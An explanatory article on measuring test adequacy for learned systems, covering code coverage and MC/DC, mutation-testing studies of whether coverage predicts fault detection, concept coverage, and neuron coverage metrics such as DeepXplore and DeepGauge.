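# Concept coverage for testing learned systems

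## What code coverage measures, and why learned systems need a different unit

Concept coverage measures how thoroughly testers have tested a learned system. A learned system is one in which at least one component got its behaviour from training on data, such as a car's pedestrian detector or a chatbot. Testers list concepts, which are properties of an input, or of the situation it shows, that may matter to correct behaviour. Examples include fog, a pedestrian outside a crossing and a request for legal advice. Concept coverage is the share of the listed concepts that appear in at least one test. The idea comes from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code its tests have run and which programmers have used for decades.

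### Test suites, oracles and adequacy criteria

A test suite, such as a language model benchmark, is a set of inputs to a system together with the rules for passing or failing. The oracle is the rule or person that decides whether an output is correct. The oracle for a crash is trivial because anyone can see one, but for some other failures it is very hard to build. For example, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) remark in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another file system that works. A fault is a defect in the software. It does harm only when an input triggers it and the output is wrong, which *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, calls a failure.

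Testers want to know whether a suite will find a program's faults. Groce and colleagues point out that answering this directly would require a list of all the faults, which would make the tests unnecessary. Testers therefore use an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a suite has exercised enough of the program. In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart called for criteria strong enough that any program passing an adequate suite would be free of errors. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no computable criterion could meet their conditions and turned to workable approximations.

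Most of the approximations are lists. Pezzè and Young (2007) describe a criterion as a set of obligations, such as running a particular line or taking a particular branch, each of which at least one test must meet. These obligations are the coverage units. Coverage is the fraction of units met, and a team that sets a minimum, perhaps 0.9, has a rule for when to stop testing. Coverage can also be measured when every test passes, which is when testers find it hardest to tell a good program from a weak test suite.

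### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Statement coverage, the share of a program's executable statements that the test suite runs, is a weak criterion. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA report, gives a two-line program as an example. The first line divides z by x if x is above 1 and y is 0, and the second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is above 1. The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same input would have run the same statements and given the same answer.

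Branch coverage, which the aviation literature calls decision coverage, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. But many decisions combine several conditions, and a test suite can produce both outcomes while some of the conditions have no effect on the result. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the suite to show, for each condition, that changing that condition alone changes the outcome.

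Take the decision "(A and B) or C". Suppose it controls a cockpit warning that should come on if the landing gear is up (A) and the aircraft is low (B), or if a sensor has failed (C). Three conditions make eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: gear up | B: aircraft low | C: sensor failed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
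| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The warning changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy branch coverage, but a program that checked only the altitude would pass both.

Even these four tests can miss a simple slip. If the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "A and (B or C)", all four would give the same results as before, and the suite would still score 100 percent on MC/DC. A failed sensor with the gear down would then raise no warning. Now replace test 4 with a case where A is false and B and C are true. The new suite also satisfies MC/DC for the decision as it should have been written, and it exposes the mistake: the warning ought to come on, and the miswritten program leaves it off. Yet on the miswritten program this suite scores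 lower than the first one, since no two of its tests show C changing the outcome. (How well coverage predicts fault detection in general is an empirical matter; Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found a low to moderate correlation among suites of equal size.)

The case for MC/DC is that it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n inputs has 2^n combinations, but MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce counts from the software of five airborne units, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Trying every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

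MC/DC has regulatory force in aviation. The industry standard DO-178C grades airborne software by how much it affects safety. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level D requires tests for every requirement, level C adds coverage of every statement, level B adds every decision, and level A, the most critical, adds MC/DC. The US regulator's circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts the standard as one means of showing compliance, and holds any company that chooses it to all the parts that apply. Under the standard, engineers write their tests from the requirements and measure code coverage afterwards. If the tests never run some of the code, that suggests either that the testing is incomplete or that the code doesn't implement any requirement.

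### Faults of omission

The following program contains a fault that a test suite can miss while scoring 100 percent on all three measures. It is modelled on an example from the Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008).

```
status = save_file()        # returns OK, RETRY or FATAL
if status == FATAL:
    stop()
else:
    show("File saved")
```

Two tests, one in which saving succeeds and one in which it fails permanently, run every line and take both branches. Because the decision has a single condition, they also satisfy MC/DC. But when `save_file` returns RETRY, the program shows "File saved" even though it has not saved the file. The programmer should have written a third branch for this case, but coverage counts only branches that exist. A test with RETRY would expose the fault without raising the coverage score, so a team that pruned its suite by coverage would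 remove that test as redundant.

This is a fault of omission. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates omissions in the code from omissions in the design and in the requirements. A tester working from requirements that mention RETRY will write the missing test, but if the requirements omit it too, nothing in the code or the specification will prompt the tester to try it.

### Why running a network's code reveals so little

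Faults can also be in a program's data. The computer scientist John Regehr includes errors in lookup tables among the bugs that branch coverage can miss. If one precomputed value in a table is wrong, tests can cover every branch without ever reading it. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor was an error of this kind. The problem is far larger for a neural network, because its code is short and general, and almost everything particular about its behaviour lies in a very large table of numbers.

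Those numbers are weights. A network has layers, each made up of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most popular function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. With weights 2 and −3 and a constant of −0.1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give an activation of 0.3. Swapping the inputs gives a sum of −1.2, so the activation is 0. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the full list of activations from one hidden layer is a hidden state. The term is most common for language models, which compute a hidden state for each word or piece of a word. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's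 errors on the training data.

Both of those calculations run the same lines of code, as does every other neuron in the layer, on every input. The only decision in that code is whether the sum is negative, and a single pass through a large network will normally produce both outcomes because there are thousands of neurons. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that, for most of the systems it tested, one randomly picked input ran 100 percent of the code while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. An untrained network with random weights would get the same code coverage as the trained one.

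In one of their test cases, a steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. Both runs used the same code, but the lighting was different. To catch this failure in advance, a tester would have needed to cover lighting conditions rather than lines of code.

Testers of ordinary programs assume, usually with reason, that inputs that run the same code are alike, so one can stand in for the others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that this assumption fails for networks, and points to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool the network. A learned system's answers are also harder to check. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, notes that people typically have to confirm by hand whether the answers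 are right, and its comparison with traditional software testing lists the adequacy criterion for machine learning as "unknown". In aviation, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE was drafting separate guidelines for airborne systems that use machine learning, and aimed to publish them in June 2026.

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of statements. Unlike statements, neurons carry what the network has learned, but a tester cannot tell what a given neuron stands for. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object in *RACC* that most of what a language model's neurons encode has no bearing on safety. The other candidate unit is the concept, which an engineer can name, argue about and photograph examples of.

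### The general formula and its four choices

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines coverage in a form general enough for any unit: the number of test requirements that the suite satisfies, divided by the number of all requirements. For concepts, let C be the concept list and T the test suite. For each concept c there is a concept detector d_c, which gives 1 if an input x contains the concept and 0 if it does not. Then:

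```
                    number of concepts c in C with d_c(x) = 1 for some test x in T
concept coverage =  --------------------------------------------------------------
                                      number of concepts in C
```

The formula does not use the oracle, so a foggy image counts towards the coverage of fog whether the car brakes or drives on. Zhu and colleagues likewise measure coverage separately from checking outputs, whereas Pezzè and Young also require the tests to pass before they call a suite adequate.

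Suppose the list holds six road-scene concepts and the suite holds four images:

| Image | Fog | Night | Rain | Pedestrian outside a crossing | Cyclist | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six columns contain a 1, so concept coverage is 4/6, or 67 percent, and the engineers know to look for examples of fog and roadworks. That figure depends on four choices that every version of the metric requires: which concepts to list, which detector to use, what counts as exercising a concept, and which concepts are relevant.

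The list comes first because the number of concepts on it is the denominator. If the engineers split night into lit and unlit roads, and both night images happen to show street lamps, coverage drops to 4/7, or 57 percent. The list doesn't include animals on the road, so their absence from the images does not lower the score. Concept coverage can therefore still miss faults of omission, because the list itself can be incomplete.

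The detector may be a person, a label, another model or a measurement inside the network, and it can be wrong. If a classifier labeled the spray in image 2 as fog, coverage would rise to 5/6, or 83 percent, even though no test contains fog.

One image is also a low bar for calling a concept exercised. If the engineers required two, the pedestrian would no longer count and the score would be 3/6. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no count with a grade for each concept, based on how strongly it shows up in a benchmark compared with the average concept there.

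Relevance depends on where the system will work. For a taxi service in a city that never has fog, the engineers could remove fog from the list and report 4/5, or 80 percent. Depending on such choices, the same four images give coverage figures from 50 to 83 percent, all calculated correctly. Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same choices.

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes all four choices explicitly, though it measures the variety of a language model's training data rather than that of a test suite. Its units are features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from the model's activations. The list holds the features that appear in a large reference collection of text for the task at hand, and a language model picks out those relevant to the task. A feature counts as present in a sample if its activation passes a threshold,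 and one such sample is enough to cover the feature. Because the numerator counts every relevant feature in the new data, including any that the reference collection lacks, the coverage ratio could in principle exceed 100 percent.

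## Does code coverage predict fault detection?

Using concept coverage to judge a test suite assumes that suites with higher coverage find more faults. Researchers have studied the same assumption about code coverage for decades without agreeing, and two studies at the same 2014 conference reached opposite conclusions. Much of the dispute is about how to account for test suite size, a problem that also arises for any new coverage metric.

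### Mutation testing

To compare test suites by the faults they find, researchers need programs with many known faults. Real faults are hard to catalogue, so most studies plant artificial ones through mutation testing. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed condition or a missing call. The tool then runs the test suite on each mutant, and the suite kills the mutant if any test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

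Suppose the tool deletes the line that shows "File saved" from the previous section's file-saving program. A test that saves a file and checks for the message will fail, killing the mutant, but a test that only checks for crashes will pass, and the mutant will survive. Both tests have the same statement coverage of the original program, because coverage doesn't depend on the oracle. A surviving mutant also suggests a specific test to add, which is why Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, describe mutation testing as a promising alternative to coverage.

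Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If a loop counts up from 0 by ones and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so researchers must either inspect the survivors by hand or approximate.

Mutants are also only a substitute for real faults. The usual defence of using them is that programmers write nearly correct code, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Groce and colleagues find the evidence for both claims interesting but not compelling. They also suspect that studies using mutants overstate how well coverage predicts the detection of real faults. Mutation tools spread changes evenly, with at least one in most statements, so a suite that runs more statements can reach more mutants. Real faults may be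 distributed quite differently.

### 31,000 suites from five programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes took five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and their developers' tests. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites. For each suite they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage, which is closely related to MC/DC. They treated any mutant that survived a program's full test suite as equivalent to the original program and excluded it, which removed up to 35 percent of a program's mutants.

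Each suite received two scores. The raw score is the percentage of all non-equivalent mutants in the program that the suite kills, and the normalized score counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs. Suppose a program has 1,000 non-equivalent mutants. Suite A reaches 500 of them and kills 400, while suite B reaches 600 and kills 420. B has the higher raw score (42 percent against 40), but A has the higher normalized score (80 percent against 70) because it checks the code it runs more thoroughly.

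To measure correlation they used Kendall's τ, which compares suites in pairs. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs in which the suite with more coverage also has the higher mutation score, minus the share in which it has the lower one. A τ of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree on 90 percent of pairs. For statement coverage, with suites of all sizes mixed together, they found:

| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalized score |
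|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB is the exception because its high-coverage suites contain tests that run a lot of code but kill few of the mutants in it.

A larger suite tends to cover more code and kill more mutants, so these figures might reflect little more than size. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell. They were generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7) for raw scores and low (under 0.4) for normalized ones. For Apache POI, the raw correlation dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful, but for Joda Time it dropped to nearly zero. Stricter kinds of coverage added little because the three measures ranked suites almost identically, with a τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between each pair.

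Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore advise developers to use coverage to find under-tested parts of a program rather than set a coverage target. They also question whether the aviation requirement for MC/DC improves quality enough to justify its cost. Their data provide little evidence on that question, because even the developers' complete suites reached only 9 to 70 percent modified condition coverage, well short of what aviation rules require for the most critical software. Some earlier studies had found that coverage helps only at very high levels, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect.

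Groce and colleagues discuss two famous security bugs that show the value and limits of looking for untested code. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program skip a step in verifying a server's identity. No test could reach the skipped statement, so a coverage report would have marked it as untested. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program copied as many bytes as a remote computer requested without checking that it had that many to send, so it could leak passwords and keys. Tests could run all the surrounding code without revealing the missing check. Groce and colleagues doubt that mutation testing would have caught the bug either.

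### One suite from each of 250 projects

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, took the position of a developer who has one test suite and wants to know whether it is good enough. They collected Java projects from GitHub, each with the suite its developers had written, and obtained mutation results for about 250 of them. In a second round, they generated a new suite for each project with the tool Randoop.

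Across projects, statement coverage correlated with the mutation score at τ = 0.82 for the developers' suites and 0.54 for the generated ones. It predicted the score better than branch or path coverage did, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Gopinath and colleagues also report that statement coverage explained 94 percent of the variation in the developers' mutation scores (R² = 0.94), but that figure overstates the fit. They forced the fitted line through zero and, judging by their published numbers, measured variation from zero rather than from the average score, which normally gives a higher R². The τ of 0.82 is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on a fitted line.

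The two studies compared very different sets of suites. Test suites on GitHub run anywhere from almost none to almost all of a project's code, and a suite that runs a tenth of the code will rarely kill more mutants than one that runs nine tenths. Random suites of equal size from one program differ only in which tests happened to be selected. Groce and colleagues doubt that anyone would need to choose between such similar suites.

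A web note on the GitHub study, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), also objects to the normalized score. Suppose every suite kills 80 percent of the mutants it reaches. Coverage then predicts the raw score perfectly, but the normalized score is 80 percent for every suite and cannot correlate with anything. A low correlation with the normalized score is therefore not evidence that coverage is uninformative. The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why the raw correlations also fell once suite size was fixed.

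### What fixing the size does

Holmes and Gopinath, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* with six others (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way.

Inozemtseva and Holmes treated suite size as a confounder that raises both coverage and fault detection, making them look related. But developers may write more tests because they want to cover more code. In that case, coverage improves fault detection through the extra tests, and comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the effect that the study was meant to measure. The correlations can't show which explanation is right. A 2015 blog post, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, points out that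 duplicating every test doubles a suite's size without finding any new faults, so size clearly isn't the cause in that case.

The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since one test may run a few instructions and another millions. Chen and colleagues point out that developers don't aim for a particular number of tests or pick them at random from a pool.

The rest of the argument is statistical and applies most directly to a 2018 study in which Papadakis and colleagues drew random suites of fixed size and correlated each suite's mutation score with whether that suite detected one particular real fault. Detection is binary, so if nearly every suite detects the fault, there is hardly any variation for the mutation score to predict.

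Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a fault in the Closure compiler, labeled Closure-100. The pool holds 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect the fault. A random suite containing 10 percent of the pool leaves out any given test with probability 0.9, so it misses all 23 with probability of about 0.9^23, or 0.09. It therefore detects the fault with probability p = 0.91. If mutation scores follow a bell curve, the highest correlation anyone could observe is:

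```
r_max = φ(z) / √(p × (1 − p))
```

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that a random value exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. With p = 0.5, the maximum correlation is 0.80. For Closure-100 at 10 percent of the pool, the observed correlation was 0.31, which is low on the usual scale, but the maximum possible was only 0.56. At 20 percent of the pool, almost every suite detects the fault, and the observed correlation was 0.12. When the researchers let suite size vary between 0 and 20 percent of the pool, the observed correlation was 0.70.

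Fixing the size strengthened the correlation for another fault, Lang-51, from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70. Only one test in the pool detects this fault. If size were a confounder, fixing it should weaken the correlation for every fault.

This ceiling does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that a suite killed rather than whether it detected a single fault. The objections about causes and about random suites do apply to their study. Their advice against coverage targets may still be sound, but the drop in correlation only weakly supports it.

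### Coverage against random selection

Chen and colleagues used each criterion to select tests, so they could compare criteria without fixing the suite size in advance. They used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java programs, and the developers' own tests for those programs. They went through the tests in random order, kept a test only if it covered something new, and stopped when nothing new was left to cover. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and compared the results with those of random suites of the same size.

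On average, the suites chosen by coverage were more likely to detect the fault than the random ones. Until no remaining test could add coverage, they also did at least as well as suites of equal size chosen to kill mutants. The best strategy was to select tests for coverage first, then to kill the remaining mutants. But when the researchers cut suites down to the tests needed for full coverage, many no longer detected the fault, whereas most of those cut down based on the mutants killed still did.

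This experiment is better evidence for coverage than the correlations because it uses real faults and a fair baseline. An important limit is that the developers' tests for each Defects4J fault include at least one that detects it. The experiment therefore shows that coverage helps pick useful tests when the pool already contains one that detects the fault. This is easier than using coverage to prompt a tester to write that test.

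### Suites from different methods

Coverage seems to distinguish between testing methods better than it ranks suites produced by the same method. Groce and colleagues generated 192 suites for each of two versions of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, running a random test generator for 30 minutes per suite, and estimated how many real faults each suite found. The correlation between branch coverage and the number of faults found was 0.31 for one engine version and 0.36 for the other. But half of the suites came from an improved generator, which typically raised both coverage and fault detection. When the researchers grouped the suites by engine version and generator, the positive correlation disappeared in three of the four groups.

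Tests written by language models show a similar pattern. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the older studies with 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for Java methods from Defects4J. The number of tests in a suite hardly mattered. Models whose suites had higher average coverage tended to have higher mutation scores, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82. Among suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs was typically below 0.2.

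Those figures come from models that were given the corrected code. When the models were given the faulty version, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage no longer reliably predicted whether the tests would expose the bug. A model that takes faulty code as its specification may write a test that expects the wrong answer, and that test will cover the fault and pass.

Coverage is also uninformative when every suite covers nearly all the code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites ran almost every line, and the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was only 0.11.

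### Probabilistic coupling

Chen and colleagues also propose a way to judge a coverage criterion without running simulations. A criterion sets goals, such as running a particular statement or killing a particular mutant. The probabilistic coupling between a goal and a known fault is the chance that a test meeting the goal also detects the fault. The table below is modelled on their example, with four tests, four goals and one fault:

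| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | yes | yes | no | no | |
| Meets goal 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 2/2 = 1 |
| Meets goal 2 | no | yes | yes | no | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Meets goal 3 | no | no | yes | yes | 0/2 = 0 |
| Meets goal 4 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Most goals are unrelated to any given fault, so Chen and colleagues take the highest coupling in the list, which is 1 here. Any suite that meets goal 1 must contain test 1 or test 2, so it will detect the fault. Without goal 1, the highest coupling would be 0.5, and test 3 alone would meet every goal that can be met but miss the fault.

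Across the 231 real faults, the highest coupling was close to the measured probability that a suite meeting all the goals would detect the fault. The highest coupling is only an approximation because it doesn't account for how the goals overlap.

The same calculation works for concepts. Suppose a tester has ten foggy road images, and a car's known weakness in fog shows up on three of them. The coupling between "include fog" and that weakness is then 0.3. A suite with one of the ten images, picked at random, covers fog but has a 70 percent chance of missing the weakness.

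### What a study of a new metric must do

A study of a new coverage metric should measure how often suites find real failures, because planted faults may favor the metric. Groce and colleagues add that the study should include many systems and suites from several testing methods, since random subsets of one suite have few differences for coverage to detect.

An evaluation of concept coverage also needs a baseline of random suites that take the same effort. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring effort directly, for example as running time, instead of counting tests. For concept coverage, it might include the hours people spend collecting and labeling images. If suites chosen for their concepts find no more failures than random suites that take equal effort, the metric doesn't help choose tests, however well it correlates with failures found.

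A study that reports correlations should also report the highest values possible given how often the suites detected each failure. It should state its causal assumptions too, so readers can tell whether holding suite size fixed removes a distortion or part of coverage's effect.

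## Neuron coverage in neural networks

Neuron coverage was the first coverage metric designed for neural networks. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs. They argued that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so a test suite that activates more neurons tests more of what the network has learned. Other researchers soon proposed stricter versions. In later experiments, researchers found that increasing neuron coverage can make a test suite worse.

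### The definition and its threshold

A neuron counts as covered if its activation passes a threshold t on at least one test input. Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. Then:

```
                   number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for some input x in T
neuron coverage =  -----------------------------------------------------------------

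number of neurons in N
```

(The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" inputs in place of "for some", but in their experiments Pei and colleagues count a neuron as soon as one input activates it.)

Layers can produce numbers in very different ranges. Where they do, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's activations separately for every input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a layer has six neurons and the suite has two images:

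| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Covered at t = 0 | Covered at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Coverage is 4/6 (67 percent) at a threshold of 0 and 2/6 (33 percent) at 0.75, and the definition doesn't favor either threshold. The difference in coverage can be much larger in large networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on suites of 100 ordinary images. Average coverage was 86 percent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent at 0.75.

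Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps or steered a car. Code coverage was 100 percent for every network, but neuron coverage ranged from 0.3 to 33.1 percent at an activation threshold of 0.75.

Neuron coverage at that threshold is therefore harder to satisfy than code coverage, but this does not show that it detects weak test suites. With a low threshold, it can be almost as easy to satisfy as code coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training inputs can be enough for 100 percent neuron coverage. They also found that a handful of their generated tests could reach a high score even though none of them fooled the network.

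### How DeepXplore searches for failures

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, because its oracle is disagreement between them. It starts from an input on which all the networks agree, such as an image that they all read as an 8. It then picks one network at random and changes the pixels step by step to increase this total:

```
  the other networks' confidence that the image is an 8
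− λ1 × the chosen network's confidence that it is an 8
+ λ2 × the activation of a neuron that no test has covered yet
```

The first two terms push the chosen network away from the original answer while keeping the others on it. The third term raises neuron coverage. The coefficients λ1 and λ2 set the balance among the terms. Because a network is a mathematical function with known weights, the tool can calculate which pixel changes will raise the total. Constraints keep the changes plausible. For photographs, the tool may only brighten or darken the whole image, block out one rectangle, or add small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

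To see what the coverage term contributed, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 handwritten digits with the term switched off and then on. They did this three times:

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | Average pixel change, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

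With the coverage term on, the tool found 10 to 14 percent fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because many disagreements can share one cause, and the ones found with the term on were more diverse. But their measure of diversity, shown in the last column, is the total pixel difference between each generated image and its starting image. A higher value means that the tool altered the images more, which doesn't establish that the failures had more causes.

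### Finer coverage units

Since basic neuron coverage treats a neuron as finished after one activation, researchers looked for units that are harder to cover. Several came from DeepGauge, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018. The main proposals differ in what they count:

| Metric | Coverage unit | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | a neuron | an activation above the threshold |
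| k-multisection coverage | one of k equal sections of a neuron's normal range | an activation within that section |
| Boundary coverage | the region beyond either end of a neuron's normal range | an activation in that region |
| Top-k coverage | a neuron | being among the k most active neurons in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | a pair of neurons in adjacent layers | two inputs that switch both neurons while the rest of the first layer stays as it was |
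| Surprise coverage | a band of distances from the training data | an input at that distance |

DeepGauge introduced the multisection, boundary and top-k metrics. A neuron's normal range runs from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data. Suppose that range is 0 to 10 and multisection coverage divides it into five equal sections. Four tests with activations of 1, 5, 5.5 and 12 cover two of the five sections and the upper boundary region. Basic neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would count the neuron as covered after the first test.

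The sign-sign metric adapts MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of condition and decision neurons if both neurons switch between active and inactive while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its state. Any test suite that covers every such pair also covers every neuron, so the metric is stricter than basic neuron coverage.

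It is also looser than MC/DC, as an example from their paper shows. Neuron D adds up 2 × A, −7 × B and 1 × C:

| | A | B | C | Sum for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

A goes from active to inactive, and so does D. C is inactive both times. B counts as active both times, because the definition treats a sum of exactly zero as active. The two inputs therefore cover the pair A and D. But D changes because B rose from 0 to 2. If only A had changed, D's sum would have been 0 and D would still have counted as active. In MC/DC the other conditions keep the same values, whereas here the other neurons only have to stay on the same side of zero.

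Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit-reading networks and reached between 86.7 and 100 percent sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning that the network classified two nearly identical images differently. The approach can find failures, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs because a tester has to compare every input with every other input.

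Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, uses the activations of many neurons together. For each test input, it measures how far the activations lie from those the network produced on its training data. A suite scores well if its inputs range from familiar to very unusual. A tester can use the metric to detect that an input is unusual, but not to determine whether the cause is fog or a broken camera.

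The evidence for these refinements was often indirect. DeepGauge, for example, compared coverage before and after adding adversarial inputs to a suite. Coverage tended to rise, which suggested that the metrics respond to failures, but the larger suite could also explain the rise.

### What happens when a generator maximizes coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption behind DeepXplore and similar tools, that test generation should aim to raise neuron coverage. They used eight networks, of which four read handwritten digits, two classified small photographs and two steered a car. To build each test suite, they altered 100 images with one of two standard attack algorithms, which search for small pixel changes that make a network answer wrongly. To switch on inactive neurons, they added a term to the attacks that penalizes uneven activation within a layer. They varied the weight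 of this term and other settings to generate 2,095 suites containing more than 200,000 images in total.

They then compared each suite's neuron coverage with three properties. Defect detection is the share of images that the network gets wrong. Naturalness is how realistic the images are, according to two automatic scores. Output impartiality is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the possible classes, which matters because a suite that always produces the same answer leaves most of the network's behaviour untested. Different combinations of network, attack, threshold and score gave 64 correlations for each property:

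| Property | Strongly positive (0.7 or more) | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Neuron coverage correlated strongly with defect detection in only two settings, which used the same network and attack with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. In both settings, higher coverage was also associated with much less impartial outputs.

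Most of the negative correlations with defect detection were weak, so the table is better evidence that neuron coverage is uninformative than that it is harmful. The ceiling described in the previous section may have weakened some correlations, since the attack succeeded on every image in about 23 percent of the suites.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that giving more weight to neuron coverage made attacks less successful. Without the coverage term, the attacks succeeded on 65 percent of images on average. As the researchers raised the term's weight in steps from 1 to 100,000, the success rate fell from 53 to 35 percent. The attack can make only limited changes to an image, and the changes that activate more neurons are often different from those that cause the network to make errors.

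A generator can raise neuron coverage without improving the tests. In one experiment, researchers took 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40 percent, but the network classified 45 percent of the altered images as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so altering other digits to be classified as 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

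Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but were still labeled with the steering angle for the original photograph. Nobody could steer correctly from a white image, so a wrong answer on one is not evidence of a fault in the network.

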